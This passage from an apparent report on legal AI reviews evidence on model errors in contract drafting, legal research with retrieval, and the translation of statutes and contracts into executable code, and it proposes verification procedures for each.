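If the drafter tells the model about each unusual term, the model doesn't have to guess it, but Arbel and Hoffman did not test whether models then draft the term faithfully. A model told that a licensee may sublicense freely could still add the usual "with the Licensor's prior written consent", so the drafter should check for such additions.

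A second model is a weak check on such terms because models tend to make the same mistakes. In the 119-contract test, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.54. With an average error rate of 12.6%, this means that when one model got a clause wrong, another also got it wrong about 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 12.6%.

### Asking a model to find the flaws

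Another option is to have a model check the finished draft for flaws. Roy Choudhury and colleagues built the CLAUSE benchmark to test this. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to plant flaws in real contracts, producing more than 7,500 altered versions. The flaws were of five kinds: ambiguity, omission, inconsistent terminology, faulty structure (such as a broken cross-reference) and contradiction. Each kind came in two forms, conflicting with either the rest of the contract or outside law. Three language-processing researchers checked a quarter of the flaws and accepted 98.6% of those. A legal expert reviewed the categories.

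In the simplest task, four models had to say whether a contract contained a flaw. Gemini 2.5 Flash found more than 90% of the flawed contracts in the part of the benchmark built from CUAD, but only about 48% of the contracts it flagged were flawed. About half the contracts in the test had a flaw, so always answering "yes" would have worked about as well. The published figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged roughly 95% of the contracts with no planted flaw. GPT-4o mini flagged fewer contracts but missed about half of the flawed ones.

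The models were even worse at naming the law that a flawed clause broke. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, but its answers matched the right law less than 14% of the time. Its explanations scored around 4 out of 5 for clarity but about 2 to 2.6 for completeness, so a reader could easily think the analysis was better than it was.

These are small or older models, and current ones would probably score higher. But the result is a good reason not to rely on a general question such as "Is anything wrong with this contract?", because a model that nearly always answers "yes" doesn't help the lawyer decide where to look.

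Self-review seems to help a little in more recent systems. Blockchain News reports that agents working on Harvey's tasks raised their pass rates by an average of 1.5 percentage points when they checked and revised their drafts. The agents that revised may also have been better in other ways, so revision could account for only part of the gain.

### A drafting procedure

A safer process gives the model less to write and checks the result with narrow questions. It has five steps.

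1. **Record the agreed terms.** The lawyer puts each term in its own row, including every departure from usual practice, and lists any subject the parties have not discussed.
2. **Copy approved clauses.** The model may suggest which clause from the firm's library fits each row, but a program copies the text. A model that retypes a clause can change a word without anyone noticing.
3. **Fill in a few fields.** The model supplies only names, dates, amounts and choices from a fixed list.
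4. **Run automatic checks.** A program tests the definitions, cross-references and numbers.
5. **Compare the draft with the agreed terms.** The comparison goes from each row to the draft, and then from each clause back to the rows.

The definitions check looks for every capitalised term in the contract's list of definitions. It flags terms that are defined twice or not at all, and definitions that the contract never uses. Company names and words at the start of sentences will cause false alarms, but a firm can build a list of exceptions. The cross-reference check confirms that each clause number cited exists and that the heading after it is correct. The numbers check compares every amount and period in the contract against the agreed terms or the approved template, and confirms that words and figures match wherever the contract gives both.

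The final comparison needs to check that every row appears in the draft, which catches omissions, and that every clause in the draft has a matching row, which catches terms nobody agreed to, such as the invented liability cap. A clause from the approved library can fail the second check too, since the firm's approval doesn't mean that the other side, or even the client, has accepted it. Before sending the draft, the lawyer should ask the client about any clause without a matching row.

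Researchers have built parts of this process. *Retrieval-Augmented Multi-Agent System for Rapid Statement of Work Generation* (2025) describes a system for drafting statements of work, which set out the tasks, dates and price of a project. The system uses simple rules to check that the document has a title, dates and payment terms, and a separate model to find weak or missing clauses on subjects such as liability and termination. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* describes a method that splits a template into its key concepts and tests whether the contract supports each one, which is called an entailment check. The method also builds a library of approved terms from the concepts that fail.

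### Applying the procedure to a faulty clause

Suppose the supplier and the customer have agreed on New York law and a liability cap of twice the annual Fees. They have also agreed that the cap will not apply to breaches of confidentiality or to deliberate breaches. The contract defines "Fees". Clause 7 covers confidentiality and Clause 8 covers insurance. A model writes this:

> 9.2 The Supplier's total liability under this Agreement shall not exceed the Annual Charges paid in the twelve months before the claim, except for losses caused by a breach of Clause 8 (Confidentiality). The Customer shall notify the Supplier of any claim within thirty (60) days. This Clause is subject to the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977.

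The clause reads smoothly and has at least seven errors.

| Error | Check that finds it | Evidence for the check |
|---|---|---|
| "Annual Charges" has no definition | Definitions | Sensible practice |
| Clause 8 covers insurance, not confidentiality | Cross-references | Sensible practice |
| "Thirty" and "60" don't match | Numbers | Sensible practice |
| The cap is one year's charges, not two | Agreed terms to draft | Partly tested |
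| Deliberate breaches have no exception | Agreed terms to draft | Partly tested |
| Nobody agreed to a deadline for notice | Draft to agreed terms | Sensible practice |
| The 1977 Act is a British statute | A list of statutes for the governing law | Sensible practice |

The best evidence for comparing a draft with its agreed terms comes from *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which describes a small model trained on Japanese law that writes a whole contract from a term sheet. The test checks whether the draft carries out each row of the term sheet and is consistent with it. The best version of the model scored 0.829 out of 1, the highest of any open model. The points it lost show that row-by-row comparison can find errors in drafts, but the researchers used the comparison to grade the contracts, not to correct them.

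PolicyGuard offers indirect support, because its narrow factual questions made GPT-4.1 more accurate at reviewing existing contracts. Such questions would catch both the low cap and the missing exception here, but nobody appears to have measured how much they improve new drafts.

None of these studies tested the definitions, cross-reference or numbers checks on their own, so the case for them rests mainly on how they work. A program that looks up "Annual Charges" in a list will give the same answer every time and, unlike a model, isn't influenced by what contracts usually contain. A firm would still need to measure how many false alarms the checks raise, because lawyers may start to ignore a program that flags every company name.

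Copying approved text is also untested as a way to reduce errors, but it would have prevented most of the errors in this clause. The firm's template could look like this:

> 9.2 The Supplier's total liability under this Agreement shall not exceed [MULTIPLE] times the Fees paid in the twelve months before the claim, except for losses caused by [EXCEPTIONS].

The model would have to supply a number for the first field and choose from a list of approved exceptions for the second. It would have no opportunity to rename the Fees, add a notice period or cite a statute. A program could insert the clause numbers itself, which would keep them correct if someone later added a clause. With both fields filled in, the clause reads:

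> 9.2 The Supplier's total liability under this Agreement shall not exceed two times the Fees paid in the twelve months before the claim, except for losses caused by (a) a breach of Clause 7 (Confidentiality) or (b) a deliberate breach of this Agreement by the Supplier.

The model could still enter "one" instead of "two" or leave out the second exception, so the comparison with the agreed terms is still necessary. The template may also be out of date. If a court has refused to enforce its wording, a program that copies it exactly will repeat that wording in every contract, and none of the checks in the table will detect the problem.

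Templates help least with unusual terms, which are also the hardest for models to predict. A firm's library is unlikely to contain a licence that lets the licensee sublicense to anyone, so someone has to write that clause from scratch. If a model writes it, the lawyer should ask a specific question about the result, such as "Can the Licensee sublicense without the Licensor's consent?", and read the whole clause for conditions that would take the right away.

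## Answering legal questions from retrieved sources

A contract review starts with the document, but answering a legal question usually requires finding the law as well. A model can answer from what it learned in training, or a system can first search a collection of statutes and cases and have the model answer from the passages it finds. The second approach is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It makes invented citations less likely, but the system can still find the wrong law, misread it or apply it to the wrong situation.

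### What models get wrong from memory

The ChatGPT experiment by Liu and colleagues gives the longest record of invented case citations. It tested eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The error rate fell from about 25% in the oldest models to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The rise is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

If errors are independent, a brief with ten citations has about a 12% chance of containing at least one bad citation at the lower rate and about a 49% chance at the higher rate. Newer models also put more citations in each document. But Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary of the study, limits the finding to free and low-cost models, so the finding doesn't show that the strongest paid models got worse.

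As of late 2026, the best evidence concerns statutes. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) ranked 33 models on 500 questions drawn from Thai court decisions. Without a search tool, only five of the open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) recalled any Thai law. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often the newest models invent case citations, which are probably harder to get right than statutes.

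In essay answers to the Japanese bar exam, language models made errors far more often when citing precedents than when citing statutes. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) evaluates 189 answers written by GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus. A law graduate checked every mention of a statute or precedent and counted it as wrong if the source did not exist or the answer misquoted it. Of 441 mentions of precedents, 66.9% were wrong, compared with 14.8% of 2,575 mentions of statutes. These are older models and only one person did the checking, but a few disputed labels are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

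Models also answer questions about some statutes much more accurately than others. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three free models which article of a data protection law governs a given subject, such as sending data abroad. The models named the right article 94% to 100% of the time for the European Union's GDPR, but only 7% to 40% of the time for Saudi Arabia's law. Asking in Arabic instead of English made little difference. This fits the rare-fact account of hallucination, because the GDPR appears on far more web pages than the Saudi law.

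Most of the wrong answers cited a real article of the Saudi law that deals with something else. Alrajeh calls these answers fabrications, but they are misgrounded. In 40% of the wrong citations on answerable questions about that law, the article number was within three of the correct one. A program that only checks whether the article exists would accept these citations.

### What changes when the model has the law in front of it

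The Japanese study also tested the effect of giving models the relevant statutes. One version of the prompt contained sample answers to earlier exams, and another added the statutes for each question, chosen by a legally trained researcher. With the statutes added, the share of wrong mentions fell from 30.8% to 22.8% for o3, from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus, and from 11.5% to 10.2% for GPT-4o.

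This is close to a best case for retrieval, since a person had already found the right statutes. So many errors may have remained partly because the prompt contained no precedents, but Choi and colleagues do not report the two kinds of error separately for each version.

A RAG system has to find the law itself. It usually works in four steps:

1. The developer splits the statutes and opinions into passages and builds an index of them.
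2. When a user asks a question, the system searches the index for passages that resemble it.
3. The system puts the best few passages into the prompt along with the question.
4. The model writes an answer and cites the passages.

Two common ways to search for sources are keyword search and embedding search. Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight. The standard formula is BM25. Embedding search uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It can match "liability cap" with "limitation of damages", which shares no words with it. Both methods score passages by their similarity to the question, so a passage can score highly without being binding law.

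*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how commercial systems can fail. The table shows them alongside the invented case *Harrow*, in which the court held that a liability cap does not protect a supplier that deliberately broke the contract.

| Failure | How it could happen with *Harrow* | What a commercial tool did |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong passage | The search returns a case about caps on damages for medical injuries | Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated idea |
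| Superseded rule | The search returns *Harrow* after a higher court has overruled it | Lexis+ AI presented a California case as good law and cited the decision that overruled it |
| Misread holding | The model reports the supplier's losing argument as the court's decision | Westlaw's tool said a court had recognised players' rights in the game Second Life, when the court was describing an announcement by the game's owner |
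| Accepted false premise | The user asks why *Harrow* banned all liability caps, and the model explains why | Ask Practical Law AI did not correct a user who thought Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision |

A single answer can combine these failures. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), the preprint of the same study, describes asking Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist. The tool named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge decided, so checking that the case exists would not reveal the error. The search had probably matched "Luther" in the judge's name to the plaintiff's name.

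An outdated rule can also reach the user through a case that is still good law. Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022, and cited a decision that used the old test but had never been overturned. Warning flags on overruled cases would not have caught this error, because the cited case had no flag.

### The first preregistered test of commercial tools

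Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of queries in the first preregistered test of AI legal research tools. Preregistration meant that they filed their questions publicly before running them, which prevented them from picking questions that made the tools look bad.

They wrote or collected 202 questions:

- 80 on general legal research, including practice questions for the bar exam
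- 70 on law that differs between courts or has recently changed
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 with a false premise

They put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI between March and May 2024, and graded the answers by hand. Another grader rescored 48 answers without seeing the original grades and agreed with those grades on 85.4% of the answers.

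Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions, gave incomplete answers to 18% and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on about 42%, incomplete on 25% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17%, but it was incomplete on 62%, mostly because it searched only articles by the company's own lawyers. Despite their similar overall hallucination rates, Lexis+ AI was more reliable than Ask Practical Law AI when it gave a complete answer. Excluding incomplete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with nearly half for each of the other two.

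The likely causes of hallucination also differed. For Lexis+ AI, poor search contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers and faulty reasoning to 28%. For Westlaw's tool, the figures were 20% and 61%, so the model often had useful passages and misread them. Better search would therefore help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include a mistake.

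All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a search tool. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and their answers were not significantly more reliable. The study counted a partly complete answer as correct if it contained no false statement, so it provides little evidence about omissions, such as a missing exception.

These products date from early 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test, so the rates do not describe current tools. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reviews some later evidence. In a randomised trial with 127 law students, those who used Vincent AI, a RAG tool, produced about as many hallucinations as those who used no AI. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations.

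In a Vals AI comparison of products from July 2025, ChatGPT answered 80% of legal research questions accurately, and the specialised legal tools answered 78% to 81%. That version of ChatGPT could search the web, which suggests that having good search may matter more than buying a specialised product. The result is not evidence that models do as well from memory.

### Eight systems on two bodies of law

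Commercial tools hide most of their workings, so a tester can't swap one part and see what changes. Das and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg could do this because they analysed systems built from known parts. They combined two search methods, BM25 and an embedding search called E5, with four models. The questions came from a set they describe in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026), which has 149 questions in English on the GDPR and 168 in French on Luxembourg's civil code.

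The study split each answer into single factual claims and checked each one for entailment. The share of hallucinated claims ranged from 1.5% to 9.5% on the GDPR and from 1.2% to 17.9% on the civil code. Das and colleagues then repeated the test on six of the eight systems with 142 new questions, half on each law, that an outside legal expert had written. The table gives the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

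| Search and model | GDPR, original questions | Civil code, original questions | GDPR, expert's questions | Civil code, expert's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% | 45.8% | 42.3% | 40.8% |
| BM25, Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1% | 41.1% | not tested | not tested |
| BM25, GPT-4 | 30.9% | 15.5% | 18.3% | 9.9% |
| BM25, GPT-5 | 20.1% | 8.3% | 22.5% | 33.8% |
| E5, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 32.1% | 25.4% | 33.8% |
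| E5, Mixtral 8x7B | 21.5% | 13.7% | not tested | not tested |
| E5, GPT-4 | 20.1% | 9.5% | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| E5, GPT-5 | 36.2% | 22.0% | 18.3% | 25.4% |

On the original questions, GPT-5 did much better with the BM25 search method than with E5, while GPT-4 did better with E5. A firm that replaces the model in its system should therefore also retest its search method.

The results on the expert's questions only partly support Das and colleagues' conclusion that they confirm the original ranking. Llama did badly on both sets, but GPT-5 with BM25, which had the lowest hallucination rate on the original civil code questions (8.3%), hallucinated in a third of its answers to the expert's questions. The best system on the new questions used GPT-4, the older model, so a company relying on the original results would not have chosen it.

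The study also reports a "strict" rate that is supposed to count only claims the evidence contradicts. It should never exceed the ordinary rate, which counts both contradicted and unsupported claims. Yet for BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code, the strict answer-level rate is 16.6% and the ordinary one is 8.3%. The study probably checked the claims against different texts for the two rates, so it is safer not to draw conclusions from the difference.

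All four models are old for late 2026, and two are small, so their rates are a poor guide to how a current system would perform. But the change in rates between the two sets of questions is a reason not to rely on any single benchmark.

### Questions that assume something false

A false-premise question assumes a rule or fact that doesn't exist. One in the Luxembourg study asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, so a good answer has to reject the question.

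A question that assumes a nonexistent legal duty is difficult for a RAG system. A statute rarely lists the duties it does not impose, so the search may find no passage that contradicts the premise. It will still return the passages most similar to the question, and these may well mention assessments, registries and the public. Without a passage that directly denies the duty, the model can combine these details into an answer that says the duty exists.

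The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. In the 2024 test of commercial tools, accuracy was higher on false-premise questions than on the other three types, partly because these were the only questions for which an answer that merely reported finding no relevant sources counted as correct. Some of the premises were also absurd. One question asked for a case in which a pedestrian could face a theft charge for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

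In the Luxembourg tests, GPT-5 with BM25 hallucinated in 30.8% of its answers to the expert's false-premise questions about the GDPR and 32.3% of those about the civil code. GPT-4 with E5 did best, at 11.5% and 6.5%. GPT-5 with BM25 had answered all 13 false-premise questions in the original set without a hallucination, but so few answers only support an error rate below about 21%.

False-premise questions produced more hallucinated answers than general research questions in ten of the twelve comparisons across the six systems and two laws. The difference was sometimes small, such as 32.3% against 30.8% for BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code. False premises seem to be a source of error, though not the main one for every system.

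Models without retrieval make the same mistake. Alrajeh asked yes-or-no questions that paired a real article with the wrong subject, such as whether Article 20 of the GDPR governs the reporting of data breaches. The models answered yes to 19.2% of the false pairings. People without legal training are probably most at risk, because they are more likely to start with a mistaken idea of the law and less likely to notice when an answer relies on it. A user can lower the risk by asking "Does the GDPR require this?" instead of "How does the GDPR require this?", because the first question doesn't assume that the requirement exists.

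### When the search finds only part of the law

One provision often depends on another. A statute may set a general duty and leave the details to a regulation, which relies on a definition elsewhere. Similarly, a contract's liability clause may use a term defined on another page. A search that finds only the first provision gives the model a relevant passage but not enough information to answer the question.

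*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) studies this with South Korean fire-safety law. In one real question, a building owner asks whether an open-air corridor counts towards the floor area used to decide if a storey is "windowless", which affects what fire equipment it needs. The fire-safety decree defines a windowless storey but uses the definition of floor area in a decree on buildings. That decree does not mention windowless storeys, so a search for the owner's words is likely to miss it.

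The researchers tested searches on 876 questions that the National Fire Agency had answered. In the first ten results, BM25 found only 23% of the provisions needed. The best embedding search found 54%. They then tried to improve the ranking with the links between provisions, so that a passage the search had already found would raise the score of any provision it cited:

> new score = s + β × b × (1 − s)

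Here s is the provision's original similarity score, b is the bonus from the passages that cite it, and β is a weight that the developer sets. With β at 0.5 and b at 0.4, a provision with a score of 0.2 rises to 0.36, while one with a score of 0.9 rises only to 0.92. The formula therefore mostly helps provisions that the search had ranked low. The bonus is smaller for provisions that many others cite, because otherwise the first article of every act would rise to the top.

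The method raised the share of provisions found from 48.7% to 53.3% for a weaker embedding search, but only from 53.8% to 54.7% for the best one. Even with the links, nearly half the needed provisions were missing from the first ten results.

Chae and colleagues tested what models do when a needed provision is missing. They wrote 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each require two linked provisions, and gave five models both provisions, then only the first. When the models had only the first, the correct choice was "Cannot be determined with the given information", and the prompt told them to pick it if the evidence was insufficient.

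| Model | Correct with both provisions | Correctly declined with only the first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.1% | 54.4% |
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 81.7% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.5% | 51.3% |
| HyperClovaX-14B | 84.5% | 43.0% |

The models performed about equally well when they had all the relevant provisions, so a test that always supplied them would not have shown the difference between GPT-4o and the rest. HyperClovaX answered more than half the questions it had no basis for answering. Extra training on legal text made the two Qwen models more accurate when they had all the provisions they needed, but less likely to decline to answer.

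Some of the unsupported answers may have been true, because GPT-4o got 66.6% of the questions right without any provisions. A lawyer who followed the citation would still find that it didn't support the answer. The test probably makes declining easier than it is in practice, since a real question doesn't come with "cannot be determined" as an option. GPT-4o also wrote the questions, and none of the models is current, so the percentages may not apply to the systems of late 2026.

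### When the text has changed

A collection of law can quickly go out of date. Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that about half cite law that the legislature has since amended or repealed. Among Supreme Court decisions, the share was 67%.

However, a model needs the version of the law that was in force at the time of the case, which isn't always the newest. In a 2014 case, a woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused because the section then in force did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model answered correctly when given the old text, but said the sister could have the money when given the current text. Both answers cited the same section number, so checking the number would not reveal the error.

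The researchers measured this effect with 13 open-weight models. They gave each model either the old or the current version of the right section and graded the answers on the ten-point scale that Thai bar examiners use. When the section had been amended, the average score was 0.25 points lower with the current text than with the old text. When the legislature had repealed the section, so that the current law contained nothing to cite, the score fell by 0.79 points.

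The average loss of a quarter of a point understates the effect of changes to the rules, because it includes amendments that changed only the wording and made no difference to the score. On the 428 questions where the rule itself had changed, the loss was 0.45 points. That figure is still an average, while someone in the sister's position gets a single answer that is either right or wrong.

A system can avoid this error if its collection stores every version of each provision with its dates and it searches the version in force when the events took place. This also applies to contracts, since a dispute about an old one may depend on the law at the time of signing. Searching the right versions recovered part of the lost points in the Thai test, but only for models that used the search tool. None of the 53 legal benchmarks that Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined grades whether a model used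 the right version of the law.

With a search tool, 27 of the 33 models improved on their scores from memory and six got worse. The best score with search was 7.78 out of 10, so current models still lose many points even when they can look up the law.

### When a real rule does not apply

A rule can be real, current and on the right subject but still not apply to the user's case. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of an appeal against the Department of Veterans Affairs. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure sets a 30-day deadline, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives 60 days in this case because the department is a federal agency.

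Taranukhin and Shwartz propose that a legal claim needs a warrant, meaning that the law must support it in the user's circumstances. Whether it does depends on the claim, the authority cited for it, and the context, such as the place, date, parties and stage of the case. They set five tests, and the answer "Yes, 30 days, under Rule 4(a)(1)(A)" does well on most of them.

| Test | Question | Result |
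|---|---|---|
| Existence | Is the source real? | Pass |
| Support | Does the source establish the claim? | Only in part, because it sets the deadline for ordinary civil cases |
| Applicability | Does it govern this user's case? | Fail, because a federal agency is a party |
| Currency | Was it in force on the relevant date? | Pass |
| Status | Does it have the legal force the answer gives it? | Pass, because it is a binding rule |

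If the court entered judgment on May 1, 2026, the correct deadline is June 30. A person who asks on June 10 and gets the 30-day answer will believe the deadline has passed and may give up an appeal with 20 days left to file it. Conversely, someone who lost to a private company and gets the 60-day answer could file a month late and lose the right to appeal. The 30-day answer would have been correct for that person, so nobody can grade it without knowing who the parties were.

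The framework covers only claims that could change what the reader does, such as a deadline or a right to a benefit. It separately grades how the system responds when it lacks a warrant. Refusing to discuss appeals would avoid a false statement but leave the user without a deadline the rules plainly state. A better answer gives both deadlines, explains that the longer one applies because the department is a federal agency, and tells the user how to confirm it.

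Taranukhin and Shwartz piloted the tests on six questions, writing three answers to each themselves. Every answer that cited a source cited a real one on the right subject. The pilot therefore shows that the tests can distinguish a justified claim from one that merely cites a real source, but it doesn't measure how often any model fails. The closest available figures come from the 2024 test of commercial tools. Magesh and colleagues found that inapplicable law, including overruled cases and cases from the wrong court, contributed to between 23% and 38% of hallucinated answers, depending on the tool.

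Sometimes a question leaves out the fact that decides which rule applies. In one of the six pilot questions, a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating asks how many days they have to file a claim. The deadline depends on where the tenant lives, and the system has to ask because searching more statutes won't reveal that.

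## Applying rules to facts with executable code

A language model that has the right clause or statute must still apply it to the facts. It usually does this in prose, where it can drop a condition or use the wrong figure. The model can instead translate the rule and the facts into a program or a set of logical formulas. Ordinary software, called a solver, then computes the result and always gives the same answer for the same input.

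### From a clause to a program

Suppose the supplier contract contains this invented clause:

> 5.3 If the Customer pays an invoice more than 10 days after its due date, it shall pay interest on the invoice amount at 12% a year from the due date to the date of payment, up to a maximum of 5% of the invoice amount.

The customer owes $50,000 on 1 March 2026 and pays on 30 April, 60 days late. In the translation step, the model turns the clause into code (here in Python, a common programming language) and records the amount and the two dates as inputs:

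```
def late_interest(amount, due, paid):
    days_late = (paid - due).days
    if days_late <= 10:
        return 0
    interest = amount * 0.12 * days_late / 365
    return min(interest, 0.05 * amount)
```

In the execution step, the computer finds that 60 days exceeds the grace period and calculates interest of $986.30 (50,000 × 0.12 × 60 / 365). This is below the $2,500 cap, so the customer owes all of the interest.

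To explain its answer, the program can print each of these values beside the words of the clause it comes from. These printed steps are the ones the computer ran, whereas a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer, as Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme point out in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025).

Researchers often use languages better suited to rules. In Prolog, a programmer writes down rules and facts, and the computer searches for a chain of rules that proves an answer. Catala, which *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes, follows the usual structure of statutes, in which exceptions follow a general rule. An SMT solver such as Z3 takes logical formulas and determines whether any set of values makes them all true. To test whether a contract guarantees something, a user gives the solver the contract's terms along with the claim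 that it doesn't happen. If no set of values makes them all true, the contract guarantees it.

### An error that the computer carries out faithfully

Suppose the model treats the grace period as interest-free and writes `(days_late - 10)` in the interest line. The program applies the wrong rule with correct arithmetic, so it runs without error and returns $821.92, which is $164.38 less than the supplier is owed.

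Testing may not reveal the mistake. Both versions give zero for every payment up to 10 days late, and both give the capped amount for every payment at least 163 days late. Someone who tested only one invoice 5 days late and another 200 days late would approve the wrong program.

The code also assumes a 365-day year, which clause 5.3 doesn't specify. Some commercial agreements use a 360-day year, which would make the interest exactly $1,000.

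A solver prevents arithmetic slips, skipped steps and answers that change from one run to the next, but not misread clauses, wrong facts or hidden assumptions. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls such translation errors silent, unlike loud ones such as an invented function, which stops the program. In its small experiment, the researchers accepted several wrong translations as correct and noticed only while writing the paper. The model also left out time limits unless someone asked for them.

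### Tax cases, with a price on each mistake

Much of the research uses SARA, a set of nine lightly edited sections of the American tax code and 376 invented cases. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020) describes a manual translation of both into Prolog. That translation answers every question correctly, according to *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023), so later work tests whether a model can do the translating.

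Jurayj and colleagues used the 100 cases that ask how much tax someone owes, and they priced each result:

- If the system overstates the tax, the cost is the whole overpayment.
- If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 or 10% of the true amount, whichever is greater, the cost is a penalty of 20% of the shortfall.
- If it declines to answer, the cost is $270, the average an American spends on filing.
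- Anything else costs nothing.

For someone who owes $20,000, an answer of $28,000 costs $8,000 and an answer of $12,000 costs $1,600. A program that failed to run or took more than ten seconds counted as declining to answer.

| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, answering directly | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3, translating the statute and the facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
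| GPT-5, answering directly | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5, translating the statute and the facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-4.1, translating only the facts | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |
| GPT-5, translating only the facts | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |

GPT-5 got fewer cases right when it wrote the whole program, but its average cost fell by more than half because it declined a third of the cases. In the last two rows, the models used the hand-written statute and five similar cases that people had already translated. GPT-4.1 made one fewer mistake than GPT-5 in those rows, but its cost was about 16 times as high, probably because of a few large errors. Its margin of error was $342, which was more than its cost.

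The prices are rough because they include no cost for a small underpayment. The $16 result also depends on expert translation. The paper's text gives that figure for a version that solved each case twice and declined to answer if the results differed, but its table lists $29 for that version.

Code doesn't help every model. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tested models on difficult cases, with and without having them write both the statute and the facts in Prolog. On 35 tax calculations, o3 scored 44.4% with code and 33.5% without, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 21.9% with code and 41.2% without. The margins of error are around 15 points. On 80 questions about airline baggage fees, o3 scored 37.8% without code, 18.5% with code, and 90.8% with code after seeing worked examples. Models declined to answer more often when they wrote programs, but many of the programs that ran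 gave wrong answers.

### What the models of late 2026 can translate

Newer models translate rules into code much better, at least for tax forms. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models translate the 2025 federal and state forms and their instructions into Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Each calculated box on a form became one function. When a box's value didn't match a sample return, the system had the model rewrite that function. Han and colleagues also tried ordinary debugging, in which the model revises the program as a whole.

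| Model | Direct answers with web search | First program | Box-by-box repair | Ordinary debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 72.5% | 92.5% |

The table gives the share of returns with every box correct. The results for direct answers and programs may not be directly comparable, because the percentages are consistent with a test of 50 returns for direct answers and 40 for programs. Forty returns without an error show only that the error rate is likely below about 7%, and the test returns ran about 73% of the branches in the code. Debugging can also reduce accuracy, as it did on the 2024 forms, where GPT-6's first program got every return right but with ordinary debugging got only 86% right.

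Tax forms are close to a best case for turning rules into code. Their instructions are already written so that an ordinary taxpayer can see what to add and subtract, and a developer can test the code against completed returns. Few contracts come with such instructions or completed examples.

### Insurance policies and commercial contracts

*Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (Kant, Nabi and colleagues, 2025) shows the value of expert guidance most clearly, in an insurance experiment. Seven models judged whether a simplified hospital policy covered each of nine claims. Answering directly, five of them were right 78% of the time. When the models translated the policy into Prolog without help, those five fell to between 41% and 73%, and only o1-preview improved, slightly, to 89%. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes joined two exclusions with "and" instead of "or", so its code excluded a skydiving injury only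 if the claimant was also at least 80.

Kant and colleagues then gave models a list of the facts that every claim would contain. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini now answered all nine claims correctly in every trial, but nine claims are very few. On two longer fertility coverages from a real student plan, o1 scored 95% and 87%, while GPT-4o scored 56% and 37%.

The best results on commercial contracts come from a company that sells the method. In *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026) translated the pricing and eligibility rules of four real agreements into code once, then ran 400 synthetic events through it. A small model, GPT-5 mini, chose the clause and supplied the facts. This system was right 99.5% of the time. GPT-5.2, the best of the models that reread the contract for each event, was right 82.8% of the time. On a transport agreement with 76 branches and price brackets,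 the system scored 98% and GPT-5.2 scored 46%.

Among the models that reread the contract, 71% of errors involved the wrong variable or branch, such as charging a shipment at the rate for a different weight. These models almost never miscalculated, so code helped mainly by keeping track of the conditions.

The 99.5% does not measure how well a model translates contracts, because the company requires legal engineers to review each translation before use. Sójka and Kowalczyk publish no error rate for that step and warn that a mistake in it will repeat in every transaction until someone corrects it.

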